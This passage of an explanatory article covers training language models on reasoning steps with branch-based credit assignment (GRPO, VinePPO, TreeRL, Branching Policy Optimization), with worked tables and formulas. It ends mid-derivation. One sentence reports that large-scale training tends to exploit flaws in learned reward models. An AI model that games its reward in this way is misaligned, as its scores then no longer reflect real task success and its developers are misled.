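# Training language models by rewarding reasoning steps that help later branches succeed

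## Reasoning text, sampled branches and rewards for the final answer

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers now routinely train these models on mathematics and programming with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training adjusts the network to make successful attempts more likely. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, sometimes over many thousands of words, and checking the answer does not show which parts of that reasoning helped. A family of training methods tries to determine how much each part contributed and reward it accordingly.

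### Sampling text and restarting it

A language model writes text in tokens, which are short units such as a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, taken from a fixed vocabulary. Given a problem, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, runs the model on the longer text and draws again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability that the model puts token $y_t$ at position $t$, given the problem $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$, is usually written $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. Here $\pi$ is the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over what to write next, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions) that training changes.

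Because the draws are random, the same problem produces a different response each time. The problem plus all the reasoning written up to some point is a *prefix*, and the probabilities for the next token depend only on the prefix. A researcher can cut a response off anywhere and have the model continue from that prefix, as often as the budget allows. Each continuation that reaches a final answer is a *branch*. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) point out in *VinePPO* that restarting from an intermediate point is rarely possible in reinforcement learning. For example, Gym, a widely used toolkit of simulated environments, lets a program reset an environment only to its starting state.

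Restarting a model from its text adds some noise. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed, and recomputing them from the text can round some numbers differently. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) measures the effect on estimates of the credit due to single tokens, using a model with 7 billion parameters. Estimates from re-fed text disagreed with estimates from the exact stored state in 33.8% of 636 cases, although repeated estimates from the exact state already disagreed with each other in 15.1%. Estimates seldom switched between helpful and harmful, doing so in 3.9% of cases with re-fed text and 1.1% with the exact state. Models that use tools pose a harder problem, because restoring the text does not restore the web page or database that the model was working on, as Zhang (2026) observes in *From Reasoning to Agentic*.

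### Chains of thought

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained it without any training by putting a few worked examples, with their intermediate steps written out, before the question. The model then continued in the same form. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this technique raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 16% to 47%. Part of the gain arises because every token goes back into the network as input, so the model can use the intermediate results it has written when it samples later tokens.

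Chains have since grown much longer. Zhang puts a typical response at about 500 tokens for a problem of GSM8K's difficulty and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. To assign credit, researchers usually group the tokens into *steps*, each a line or a sentence that receives credit as a whole. For example, *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) splits the text at line breaks.

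### Rewards for right answers

Developers first used reinforcement learning to train chat models on human preferences. People compared responses, a second network learned to predict their choices, and the chat model was trained to score well with that network. Mathematics and programming tasks allow a simpler method, in which a program compares a number with the known solution or runs the model's code against test cases. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes the field's shift from learned preference scores to such checks. An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is right. In the simplest case, it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

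The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with one reward for correct answers and another for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. They did not constrain what the reasoning contained. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen that large-scale training tends to exploit such models' flaws.

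The calculation behind this kind of training is the *policy gradient*:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the average reward that the model earns with parameters $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ of a quantity is the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases it fastest, so the left-hand side is the direction that raises the average reward fastest. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training problems $x$ and the responses that the model samples for them, and $T$ is the number of tokens in a response. Inside the sum, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the direction that makes token $y_t$ more probable given the problem and the earlier tokens. The weight $w_t$ is a number that sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative weight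 makes the token less probable. Averaging over all possible responses is infeasible, so the training program averages over a sampled batch, moves the parameters a little and repeats.

All information about quality enters through $w_t$. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, sets it to the reward of the whole response. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, as Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*. As long as the baseline depends only on the problem, the average gradient stays the same. This is because probabilities must sum to one, so raising one token's probability lowers the others, and equal pushes on all sampled tokens cancel on average. With rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline also lets wrong answers contribute to the gradient, since their weight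 would otherwise be zero.

### How GRPO scores a group of responses

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that R1-Zero later used. For each problem, the model samples a group of responses. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which serves as the baseline, from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. If four responses receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from that average, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

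| Response | Reward | Reward minus average | Weight of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| D | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

*Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which would change these weights to about ±0.87. Some of the variants listed in *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) do not divide by the standard deviation, which would leave ±0.5. Either way, the signs stay the same, and GRPO still computes one number for each response, usually called the group-relative advantage, and gives it to every token in that response, whether there are 500 or 20,000.

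If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every response gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the model solves a problem with probability $q$, a group of $G$ responses contains both right and wrong answers with probability $1 - q^G - (1-q)^G$. DeepSeek used 16 responses per problem for R1-Zero. With groups of that size, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time produces a mixed group only about 15% of the time. On a selection of Olympiad-level problems, Yang and colleagues found no correct response in more than 80% of groups at the start of training.

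Zhou and colleagues give a theoretical reason for GRPO's success. As the group grows, the error of its gradient approaches the error it would have if the baseline were the model's true chance of solving the problem. Under mild conditions, no other baseline that depends only on the problem gives a smaller error. The restriction to such baselines matters because they cannot distinguish one part of a response from another.

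### The credit assignment problem

*Credit assignment* means deciding how much of a final reward each earlier step deserves. The difficulty is much older than language models. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". A short solution is enough to show it. The problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 99, and the model writes:

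- Odd numbers are the ones that 2 does not divide.
- Pair them from the two ends: 1 + 99, 3 + 97 and so on each make 100.
- There are 50 pairs, so the sum is 5,000.
- Wait, there are 50 odd numbers, which makes only 25 pairs.
- 25 × 100 = 2,500.

The answer, 2,500, is right. The pairing is the decisive step because it turns a long addition into one multiplication. The remark about divisibility is true but doesn't help. The count of 50 pairs is wrong, and the answer is right only because the next line corrects it.

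If this is response A in the table, GRPO gives all three steps a weight of +1, so training makes the pairing, the idle remark and the miscount all more probable. Suppose response B contains the same pairing and the same miscount but stops at 5,000. Every token of B gets −1, so GRPO rewards a good idea in A and penalizes the same idea in B.

Real chains of thought contain plenty of such material. *DeepSeek-R1* quotes a response in which an intermediate version of R1-Zero, partway through an equation, writes "Wait, wait" and begins the derivation again. If that response had ended in a right answer, GRPO would have given the abandoned algebra the same weight as everything else. Failed responses have the opposite problem, because GRPO discourages their sound steps along with their mistakes. Yang and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to find the first mistake in each of a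 set of wrong solutions, and more than 60% of these mistakes came after the fiftieth step. Even if Gemini misplaced some of them, a typical failure would contain dozens of sound steps that GRPO discourages.

Uniform credit is still right on average. An idle remark turns up in good and bad responses alike, so its positive and negative weights cancel over enough samples, while a decisive step collects more positive ones. But this can take many samples. According to *OPPO* (2026), giving every position in a response the same credit spreads the randomness of the final reward over all of them, including the many that had no influence on it. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Andrej Karpathy compared the procedure to "sucking supervision through a straw". Yet R1-Zero made its large gains with uniform credit, and Zhang, who calls it a crude approximation, accepts that it works for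 shorter responses. The main argument for finer credit is therefore efficiency, and that argument gets stronger as chains get longer.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, uses a second network, called a value network, to assign credit to individual tokens. The value network learns to predict the final reward from any prefix, and a token earns credit when the prediction rises. However, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that on mathematics problems these predictions were often poor and barely better than chance at ranking alternative steps.

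Since a model can restart from any prefix, a step can be judged more directly by how often the branches that follow it succeed. The model finishes the problem many times from just after the step and many times from just before it, and the difference in the rate of right answers shows what the step did. These averages over random samples are called Monte Carlo estimates. Like process supervision, they give feedback on single steps, but they need only the check on the final answer. In the sum of odd numbers, branches that start after the pairing should reach 2,500 more often than branches that start before it, and the remark about divisibility should make no difference. The miscount should lower the rate, and the drop should be larger the less often the model corrects the mistake.

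## How much a single step changes the chance of success

Suppose a model has written part of a solution and succeeds in 40% of its attempts to finish from there. It then writes one more step, after which it succeeds in 70% of attempts. The step has raised the chance of success by 30 percentage points, and this increase can serve as the step's reward.

### The value of a prefix and the advantage of a step

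Let $h_0$ be the problem on its own and $h_i$ the prefix that consists of the problem and the first $i$ steps. The *value* of a prefix is the probability that a branch continued from it ends in a right answer:

$$V(h_i) = \Pr(R = 1 \mid h_i)$$

Here the policy writes the rest of the response, and $R$ is the outcome reward, 1 or 0. The *advantage* of step $i$ is the value after the step minus the value before it:

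$$A_i = V(h_i) - V(h_{i-1})$$

A complete response has nothing left to sample, so its value is its reward $R$. The advantages of a response's $n$ steps therefore add up to $R - V(h_0)$. GRPO gives roughly this number to every token if it does not divide by the standard deviation, because the group's average reward estimates $V(h_0)$. Step advantages split the same number among the steps, and some shares can be negative.

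The value before a step is the average of the values after each of the policy's possible next steps, weighted by their probabilities. The average advantage of the next step is therefore zero at any prefix, and a step earns credit only if the value after it is higher than this average. If a model pairs the odd numbers in every attempt at a problem, that step earns no credit, even if the solution depends on it.

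Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, derive another way to read the advantage. They apply Bayes' rule to single tokens, and the same derivation holds for steps:

$$\log\frac{V(h_i)}{1-V(h_i)} - \log\frac{V(h_{i-1})}{1-V(h_{i-1})} = \log\frac{\Pr(\text{step } i \mid h_{i-1}, R=1)}{\Pr(\text{step } i \mid h_{i-1}, R=0)}$$

The left-hand side is the change in the log-odds of success. The right-hand side compares how often the step occurs in successful branches with how often it occurs in failed ones. For example, if a prefix has a value of 0.5 and a step appears in 30% of the successful branches and 10% of the failed ones, the step triples the odds of success from 1:1 to 3:1. The value rises to 0.75, so the advantage is 0.25.

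### VinePPO

VinePPO, the method of Kazemnejad and colleagues, keeps the training procedure of PPO but replaces the value network's predictions with averages over branches. The policy writes eight responses to each problem, and the program processes each response as follows:

1. It cuts the response into steps. On GSM8K, every line is a step. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the program cuts at line breaks and punctuation marks outside formulas, then tries to divide any step longer than 100 characters, for instance at an equals sign.
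2. It feeds the prefix at each cut back into the model and samples $K$ branches, nine by default.
3. It checks the final answers and averages the rewards, which gives the estimate $\hat V(h_i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$.
4. It subtracts each estimate from the next one to get the advantage of the step between them. For the last step, it uses the response's actual reward in place of the second estimate.
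5. It gives this difference to every token of the step, as the weight $w_t$ in the policy gradient.

The program uses the branches only to estimate values. It does not train the model on them, because it has no step-by-step credit for their text.

Kazemnejad and colleagues illustrate the result with a problem about complex numbers. The model has to find $a/b$, given that $a$ and $b$ are nonzero real numbers and $(2-7i)(a+bi)$ is purely imaginary. Before the first step, the estimated chance of success is 0.4.

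| Step | Estimated value after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "We can expand the left-hand side to get" | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| $(2-7i)(a+bi) = (2a+7b) + (-7a+2b)i$ | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| The product is purely imaginary only if its real part is 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| $2a + 7b = 0$ | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| $a = -\frac{7}{2}b$, so $\frac{a}{b} = -\frac{7}{2}$ | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Only the expansion gets credit. The last three steps are also necessary, but they get none because the model always completes them once it has the expansion. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation of the rewards would give each of the five steps about 0.6.

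Mistakes have negative advantages. Another problem defines $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$ and asks for $g(4)$. The model should solve $f(x) = 4$, but it sets out to find $f(4)$ instead. The estimated advantage is −0.6 for that step and zero for the correct arithmetic that follows.

Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the advantages of reasoning steps on part of MATH and found that most were at or near zero for both models they tested. VinePPO leaves steps with zero advantage out of the update. They believe this is why a model trained with VinePPO drifts less from its starting point, at a given accuracy, than one trained with PPO.

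### Value networks compared with branches

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the two kinds of estimate by sampling 256 branches from each prefix and treating the average as the true value. For DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, VinePPO's estimates were off by 0.03 on average and the value network's by 0.11. The network sometimes gave high values to prefixes from which the model almost never succeeded. Its errors also grew towards the end of a response, while VinePPO's shrank. They suggest that the network does worse on later steps because these are more varied, whereas opening steps resemble its training data.

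Credit depends on differences between neighbouring values, which the network estimated less well. In a test with five possible next steps from the same prefix, it ranked the steps at close to chance level for most of training. Its predictions still accounted for 70% to 90% of the variation in the true values, by a standard check, but a network could score well on that check by separating easy problems from hard ones, without detecting differences in value within a response.

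Later studies found the same weakness. Wang and colleagues tested whether a PPO value network can predict if the value rises or falls between two points of a response. It was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, compared with 50% for guessing. In one response, the model moved from a correct line to the false statement "The only solution is x=0". The value estimated from branches fell by 0.992, but the network predicted a rise of 0.036. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that predictions stay nearly flat within a response while branch estimates jump, and *Hista and Numca* (2026) finds that the predictions regularly collapse to a simple baseline.

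Predicting whether a step raises or lowers the chance of success is a harsh test, because many true changes are close to zero, so the sign of their estimates is mostly noise. Wang and colleagues partly allow for this in a separate experiment that repeats the test on changes larger than their sampling noise. A standard network was still only 51.14% accurate. Their own network, which adds up a learned contribution from each token in log-odds, reached 53.94%. Using it raised PPO's overall scores on mathematical reasoning by 7.0 and 8.4 points on two models. Either small improvements in assigning credit to steps can produce large gains, or part of the gain has another source.

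### Training results

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath 7B and the smaller RhoMath 1.1B separately on GSM8K and MATH. They first fine-tuned each model on the dataset's worked solutions and then gave every method 64 responses per problem. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved on the first attempt.

| Model and dataset | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
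|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 40.3 | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 15.5 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 69.6 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 32.8 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

VinePPO also beat three other methods that give every token of a response the same weight. The comparison with PPO is the most informative because the two runs differ only in how they estimate values and because Kazemnejad and colleagues had tuned the settings for PPO. VinePPO's lead was larger on MATH, the harder dataset. At the same accuracy on the training problems, it did better on the test problems, so the gain does not come from memorizing the training set.

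Sampling the branches makes each training step slower. On MATH, an average step for RhoMath took 380 seconds with VinePPO and 80 seconds with PPO. For DeepSeekMath, it took 583 seconds with VinePPO and 312 seconds with PPO. But VinePPO needed far fewer steps, so it matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH in a third of the time for RhoMath and two-thirds of the time for DeepSeekMath. It also needs no value network, which for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 112 gigabytes of memory during training.

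These runs capped responses at 1,024 tokens, and the compute needed grows quickly with length. On average, a branch has to generate half the response, so sampling $K$ branches at each of $n$ evenly spaced cuts takes about $Kn/2$ times as many tokens as the response itself. With nine branches per cut, that is 45 times as many for a response of 10 steps and 900 times as many for one of 200. Sampling branches in parallel reduces the effect on training time, but the full procedure still takes a great deal of compute at today's response lengths. This is one reason for the tree-structured methods, in which branches share their beginnings.

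### Sampling error

An average over a few branches is a rough estimate of a probability. If the true value is $V$, the standard error of an average over $K$ independent branches, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{K}}$$

When a value of 0.4 is estimated from nine branches, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.24/9} \approx 0.16$. An advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so when both values are near 0.4, its standard error is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 0.23.

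| Branches at each prefix | Standard error of a value | Standard error of an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 128 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 192 | 0.035 | 0.05 |

With nine branches, a step that has no effect will often appear to raise or lower the chance of success by 0.2. Suppose a researcher wants to detect a true effect of 0.1 and accepts only estimates at least two standard errors from zero. The standard error of the advantage must then be 0.05, which takes about 190 branches at each prefix. Even then, the estimate would fall short of the threshold about half the time, because the threshold equals the true effect and the estimate is as likely to land below it as above it.

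The advantages of neighbouring steps also share an estimate, the success rate of the branches started between them. If those branches happen to do badly, the earlier step appears harmful and the later one helpful. An example from Kazemnejad and colleagues fits this pattern. The model has to write $\frac{4+3c}{7} + 2$ as a single fraction. Rewriting the 2 as $\frac{14}{7}$ gets an advantage of −0.3, and putting everything over the common denominator gets +0.4. Kazemnejad and colleagues comment that neither step is meaningfully wrong or insightful. The model may be prone to slips after the first step, but one unlucky batch of branches could also produce both numbers.

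This noise matters less for training than for inspecting single steps. The errors average out to zero, so the policy gradient is correct on average even with one branch per prefix, and each update combines 512 responses. On MATH, RhoMath reached 19.9% with one branch, 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine, compared with 18.1% for PPO. On GSM8K, one branch only equalled PPO. The error also shrinks to zero as the value approaches 0 or 1, which helps explain how estimates from nine branches could come within 0.03 of the reference on average.

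### A randomised experiment on text

If responses containing the word "Wait" end in wrong answers more often than others, the word may not be to blame, since hard problems could cause both the hesitation and the wrong answers. A hidden common cause like this, called a confounder, is the usual obstacle to drawing causal conclusions from records.

Branching from a fixed prefix removes confounding from the estimate of a step's effect. Given the prefix, the software draws the next step using random numbers unrelated to anything else that affects success. The text after the step depends only on the text so far and on further random numbers. The comparison therefore works like a randomized clinical trial. The branches that start after the step are the treated group, and the branches that start before it, where the model draws that step afresh, are the control group.

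Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, make the argument for reinforcement learning in general. Statisticians define the causal effect of a treatment as the difference between its outcome and the outcome of an alternative. A policy usually has many alternatives, so Pan and colleagues compare an action with what the policy would normally do:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid h, \text{step}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid h]$$

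This is exactly the advantage. They add that the simple formula is enough only when the policy observes the full state of its environment, so there are no hidden confounders. For a model that reasons in text, the prefix is the full state, apart from small numerical differences.

According to Zhang, such an estimate is correct on average provided that both groups start from the same restored state and share the same continuation policy, length limit, answer check and source of randomness. The result holds only for that set-up, because the same step can have a different effect if a researcher samples at a different temperature (a setting that controls how random the draws are) or lets another model write the branches.

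For models that use tools, the text may not record everything that matters. Zhang gives a small example of how this can make even the sign of an action's credit impossible to determine. A hidden coin lands on 0 or 1, the model's action always matches the coin, and the reward is always 1. The records are equally consistent with action 1 being half a point better than action 0 on average and with it being half a point worse, because they don't include what the action not taken would have earned.

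Even in plain text, restoring the prefix does not exactly restore the original computation. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* measured how often this changes the estimated credit of single tokens and found no clear bias. The average shift was −0.011 (95% confidence interval −0.029 to 0.006), so training on many steps should be little affected. Picking out individual tokens is riskier. In the main experiment, with four branches on each side of the comparison, the paper selected all tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5. The selections from re-fed text and from the exact stored state shared 68% of their combined tokens, compared with 84% for two runs from the exact state. The discrepancy disappeared, with every estimate at 395 positions agreeing, when the software used arithmetic routines whose results do not depend on what else the machine is processing.

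The experiment measures how the words in a step change the chance of a right answer, but it doesn't show whether those words describe how the model actually reaches its answer.

### How the chance of success moves along a chain

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, tracked the value of the prefix, which they call its "potential", along whole chains of thought. They sampled 128 responses to each of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 and kept the correct responses to problems that the model did not always solve. They then cut each of these responses into 20 pieces and estimated the value at each cut, by default with 128 branches.

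They prove that the value, averaged over chains that end in a correct answer, never falls from one token to the next. The average over all chains stays level because the average advantage is zero, but the value must end at 1 for correct chains and 0 for wrong ones. The value can still fall partway through an individual correct chain, and it did in many of them. The table gives the percentage of correct chains with each feature. The two Qwen3 models are reasoning models, trained to write long chains before they answer.

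| Model | Falls by at least 30 points | Rises by over 40 points in one piece | Still below 5% just before the end | Never falls by more than 10 points in one piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 | 40 | 20 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5 | 62 | 14 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 46 | 6 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 37 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41 | 55 | 10 | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

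The large single rises, which Bachmann and colleagues call insights, suggest that most of the difficulty lies in a few pieces of a chain. This agrees with the many near-zero advantages in VinePPO, although one piece of a long chain can contain hundreds of tokens. They call the large falls tangents and associate them with reasoning models. Their results support this only in part, since Llama 3.1 70B, a non-reasoning model, has more than twice as many tangents as Qwen3-32B. The last column probably overstates how erratic the chains are. Even if the true chance of success stayed at 0.5 throughout, sampling error alone would produce a fall of more than 10 points in more than half of chains.

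Some rises in the value match what a mathematician would call progress. In one solution by Qwen2.5-7B, the value rose when the model noticed a symmetry in the problem and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. It then rose sharply at a routine piece of arithmetic that the model tended to get wrong. In another solution, setting up a system of equations and solving it for the first variable barely changed the value, but substituting the result to get the second variable changed it a lot. So the advantage shows which steps are hard for this particular model, which may differ from the steps a person would find important.

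Chains whose value stays near zero until the end are mostly lucky guesses. In one of them, Qwen3-0.6B answers 80 after a long stretch of reasoning unrelated to that number, and the output includes an acknowledgment of this. Branch-based credit would give almost the full reward to the line with the guess. Failed guesses from the same prefix each receive slightly negative credit, so the average is zero, as always. Training still makes the right number more probable on that problem, but it doesn't improve the reasoning before it.

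Bachmann and colleagues also built chains by sampling several candidates for each piece and keeping the one with the highest estimated value. The value rose steadily along these chains, and the one chain they print in full is more concise than usual. They consider the procedure to require too much computation for practical use. They warn that with an unlimited number of candidates the search could end in a lucky guess, since a piece that states the right answer has the highest value.

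In the last experiment, weaker models received the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning chain. The first 20% was enough to raise accuracy noticeably, including on problems that the weaker model had not solved before. Qwen3-0.6B improved with chains from Qwen3-32B, a larger model in the same family, and to a lesser degree with chains from GPT-OSS-20B, a model from a different developer. A step can therefore help models other than the one that wrote it, which matters for methods that judge a step by another model's branches. However, when the weaker model receives most of a chain, some of the gain may come from text that already contains the answer.

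## Comparing branches that share a beginning

VinePPO samples branches only to estimate values. In a tree of branches, every branch also serves as a training example. The program samples a response, picks a point inside it and has the model continue several times from there. These continuations, called *siblings*, share everything before the fork, so any difference in their rewards comes from what the model wrote after it, and the program assigns credit to that part.

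### TreeRL and a tree with six leaves

Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, train models on such trees. For each problem, the program works as follows:

1. It samples $M$ complete responses, each of which starts a tree.
2. In each tree, it finds the $N$ tokens with the highest $-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which are the tokens the model wrote despite giving them a low probability. It skips tokens near the end of a response.
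3. It cuts the text just before each of these tokens and samples $T$ new branches from there.
4. It repeats the search and the sampling until it has done both $L$ times. This gives $M(1+NLT)$ complete responses, the *leaves*.
5. It checks every final answer. For each segment $s$, the text between one fork and the next, it estimates the value $V(s)$ as the share of right answers among the leaves that contain $s$.
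6. It computes the credit of each segment:

$$C(s) = \frac{\big[V(s) - V(\text{root})\big] + \big[V(s) - V(\text{parent})\big]}{\sqrt{\ell(s)}}$$

7. It gives every token in the segment the weight $C(s)$ and updates the policy.

Here $V(\text{root})$ is the share of right answers among all leaves, the parent is the segment just before $s$, and $\ell(s)$ is the number of leaves that contain $s$. The first difference compares the segment with the model's overall success on the problem, much as GRPO does. The second is the segment's advantage. The square root reduces the weight of shared segments, which would otherwise count heavily because they appear in several training sequences.

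Suppose the problem is again the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 99. The program samples two responses and forks each once by adding two new branches, which makes six leaves. Opening A pairs the numbers from the two ends, and two of its three branches reach the correct answer, 2,500. Opening B adds the numbers one after another, and only one of its three branches does. Half the leaves are correct, so $V(\text{root})$ is 0.5.

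| Segment | Leaves | Value | Value minus root | Value minus parent | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening A | 3 | 0.67 | +0.17 | +0.17 | +0.19 |
| Endings A1 and A2, right | 1 each | 1 | +0.50 | +0.33 | +0.83 |
| Ending A3, wrong | 1 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.67 | −1.17 |
| Opening B | 3 | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Ending B1, right | 1 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.67 | +1.17 |
| Endings B2 and B3, wrong | 1 each | 0 | −0.50 | −0.33 | −0.83 |

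GRPO would penalize the whole response that ends in A3, but the tree penalizes only the ending and gives the pairing a small positive credit. The tree also gives more credit to an ending that succeeds after a poor opening (B1) than to one that succeeds after a good opening (A1).

Three leaves are little evidence, though. The estimated values of the two openings differ by 0.33, with a standard error of about 0.38. Counting leaves can also distort a value when the program forks some branches more often than others. If one branch of a prefix fails and the other forks again into four right answers, counting leaves gives the prefix a value of 0.8, while averaging the two branches gives 0.5.

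Hou and colleagues compared this training with reinforcement learning on independent responses, with the same amount of sampling for both. Averaged over six mathematics and programming benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-14B scored 44.5% with trees and 41.6% without. A 9-billion-parameter GLM model scored 29.3% with trees and 27.2% without, although it did slightly worse with trees on two of the six benchmarks.

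*TreeRPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) forks at fixed intervals instead. Every 384 tokens, the model writes eight continuations of each unfinished branch, to a depth of three levels. TreeRPO averages rewards upwards one level at a time and treats each set of eight siblings as a GRPO group. Its only change to GRPO's formula is to divide by $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the siblings' average reward, instead of by the standard deviation. This keeps small differences small, whereas dividing by the standard deviation would give sibling rewards of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 the same weights as rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1.

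A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 2.9 points higher across four mathematics benchmarks when trained with TreeRPO than with GRPO, and its answers were 18.1% shorter. But GRPO received eight responses per problem, while a full tree has 512 leaves and contains about 24 times as much text. The result shows that credit from siblings can train a model well, but not that the tree makes better use of each sampled token.

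### Passing credit back to the shared prefix

When a model uses tools, a program that forks its work has to restore more than the text. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, solve this by saving a snapshot of the sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which the model works. The program samples one complete response, called the backbone, and takes snapshots at a few points along it. From each snapshot, the model tries $K-1$ alternatives to what it did in the backbone. The credit of a sibling is its reward minus the average reward of the others:

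$$\hat A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} R_j$$

In the six-leaf tree, this gives opening A's endings credits of +0.5, +0.5 and −1, and opening B's endings credits of +1, −0.5 and −0.5. The corresponding differences in TreeRL are a third smaller because the average it subtracts includes each ending's own reward. Leaving that reward out makes the advantage estimate correct on average.

He and colleagues prove that comparing siblings also reduces noise. The variance of the reward has two parts. One comes from what happens after the fork, and the other from differences in value between the prefixes that the model might have written before it. Siblings have the same prefix, so the second part drops out. In the six-leaf tree, the difference between the openings accounts for only 0.03 of the total variance of 0.25. Comparing siblings at later forks removes more variance, because the values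 of prefixes spread out as responses approach success or failure. During training, the variance of the gradient's size was 42% to 58% of GRPO's.

The steps before a fork need credit too. Branching Policy Optimization passes the fork's credit back to them, reduced by a factor $\lambda = 0.95$ for each step of distance:

$$\hat A_{t'} = \sum_{t \geq t'} \lambda^{\,t-t'} \hat A_t$$

The sum runs over the forks from step $t'$ onwards. The weakness of this rule is that the credit passed back averages zero for good and bad prefixes alike, because the siblings' credits always add up to zero. He and colleagues use this fact in proving that the noise falls. For example, if opening A belongs to the backbone and the backbone ends in A1, the step just before the fork receives 0.95 × 0.5, or about +0.48. If the backbone ends in A3, the same step receives −0.95. To find out whether an opening is good,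 the program has to compare it with other openings, as TreeRL does by starting several trees. Yet switching off the backward credit lowered success rates by 1.8 to 2.4 points, which the theory does not explain.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method as a whole reached 67.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, compared with 62.1% for GRPO and 63.5% for VinePPO. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it reached 29.8%, compared with 24.0% for GRPO and 25.1% for VinePPO. The sampling budgets differed, since the default tree produces 13 responses, from which the program draws a subset, while GRPO had eight. But a run with 13 responses and no forks reached only 62.4% on WebShop, so extra samples do not explain the gain.

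### Several answers for each chain of thought

The simplest tree forks only once, between the chain of thought and the final answer. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies this case under the name GRPO-MA, for "multi-answer". The model writes $K$ chains of thought ("thoughts") and $M$ answers after each. The estimated value $\hat V_i$ of thought $i$ is the average reward of its answers. GRPO-MA then normalizes these values across thoughts the way GRPO normalizes rewards.

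Their main result concerns the noise in this credit. Let $\sigma_i^2$ be the variance of the reward among answers to thought $i$. The error of $\hat V_i$ then has variance $\sigma_i^2/M$. To see how such errors affect the normalized credit $\hat A_i$, they use the delta method, which treats a small error in the output as the sum of the input errors, each multiplied by a derivative. The derivative of $\hat A_i$ with respect to $\hat V_k$ is

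$$\frac{1}{s}\left(\delta_{ik} - \frac{1}{K} - \frac{a_i a_k}{K-1}\right)$$

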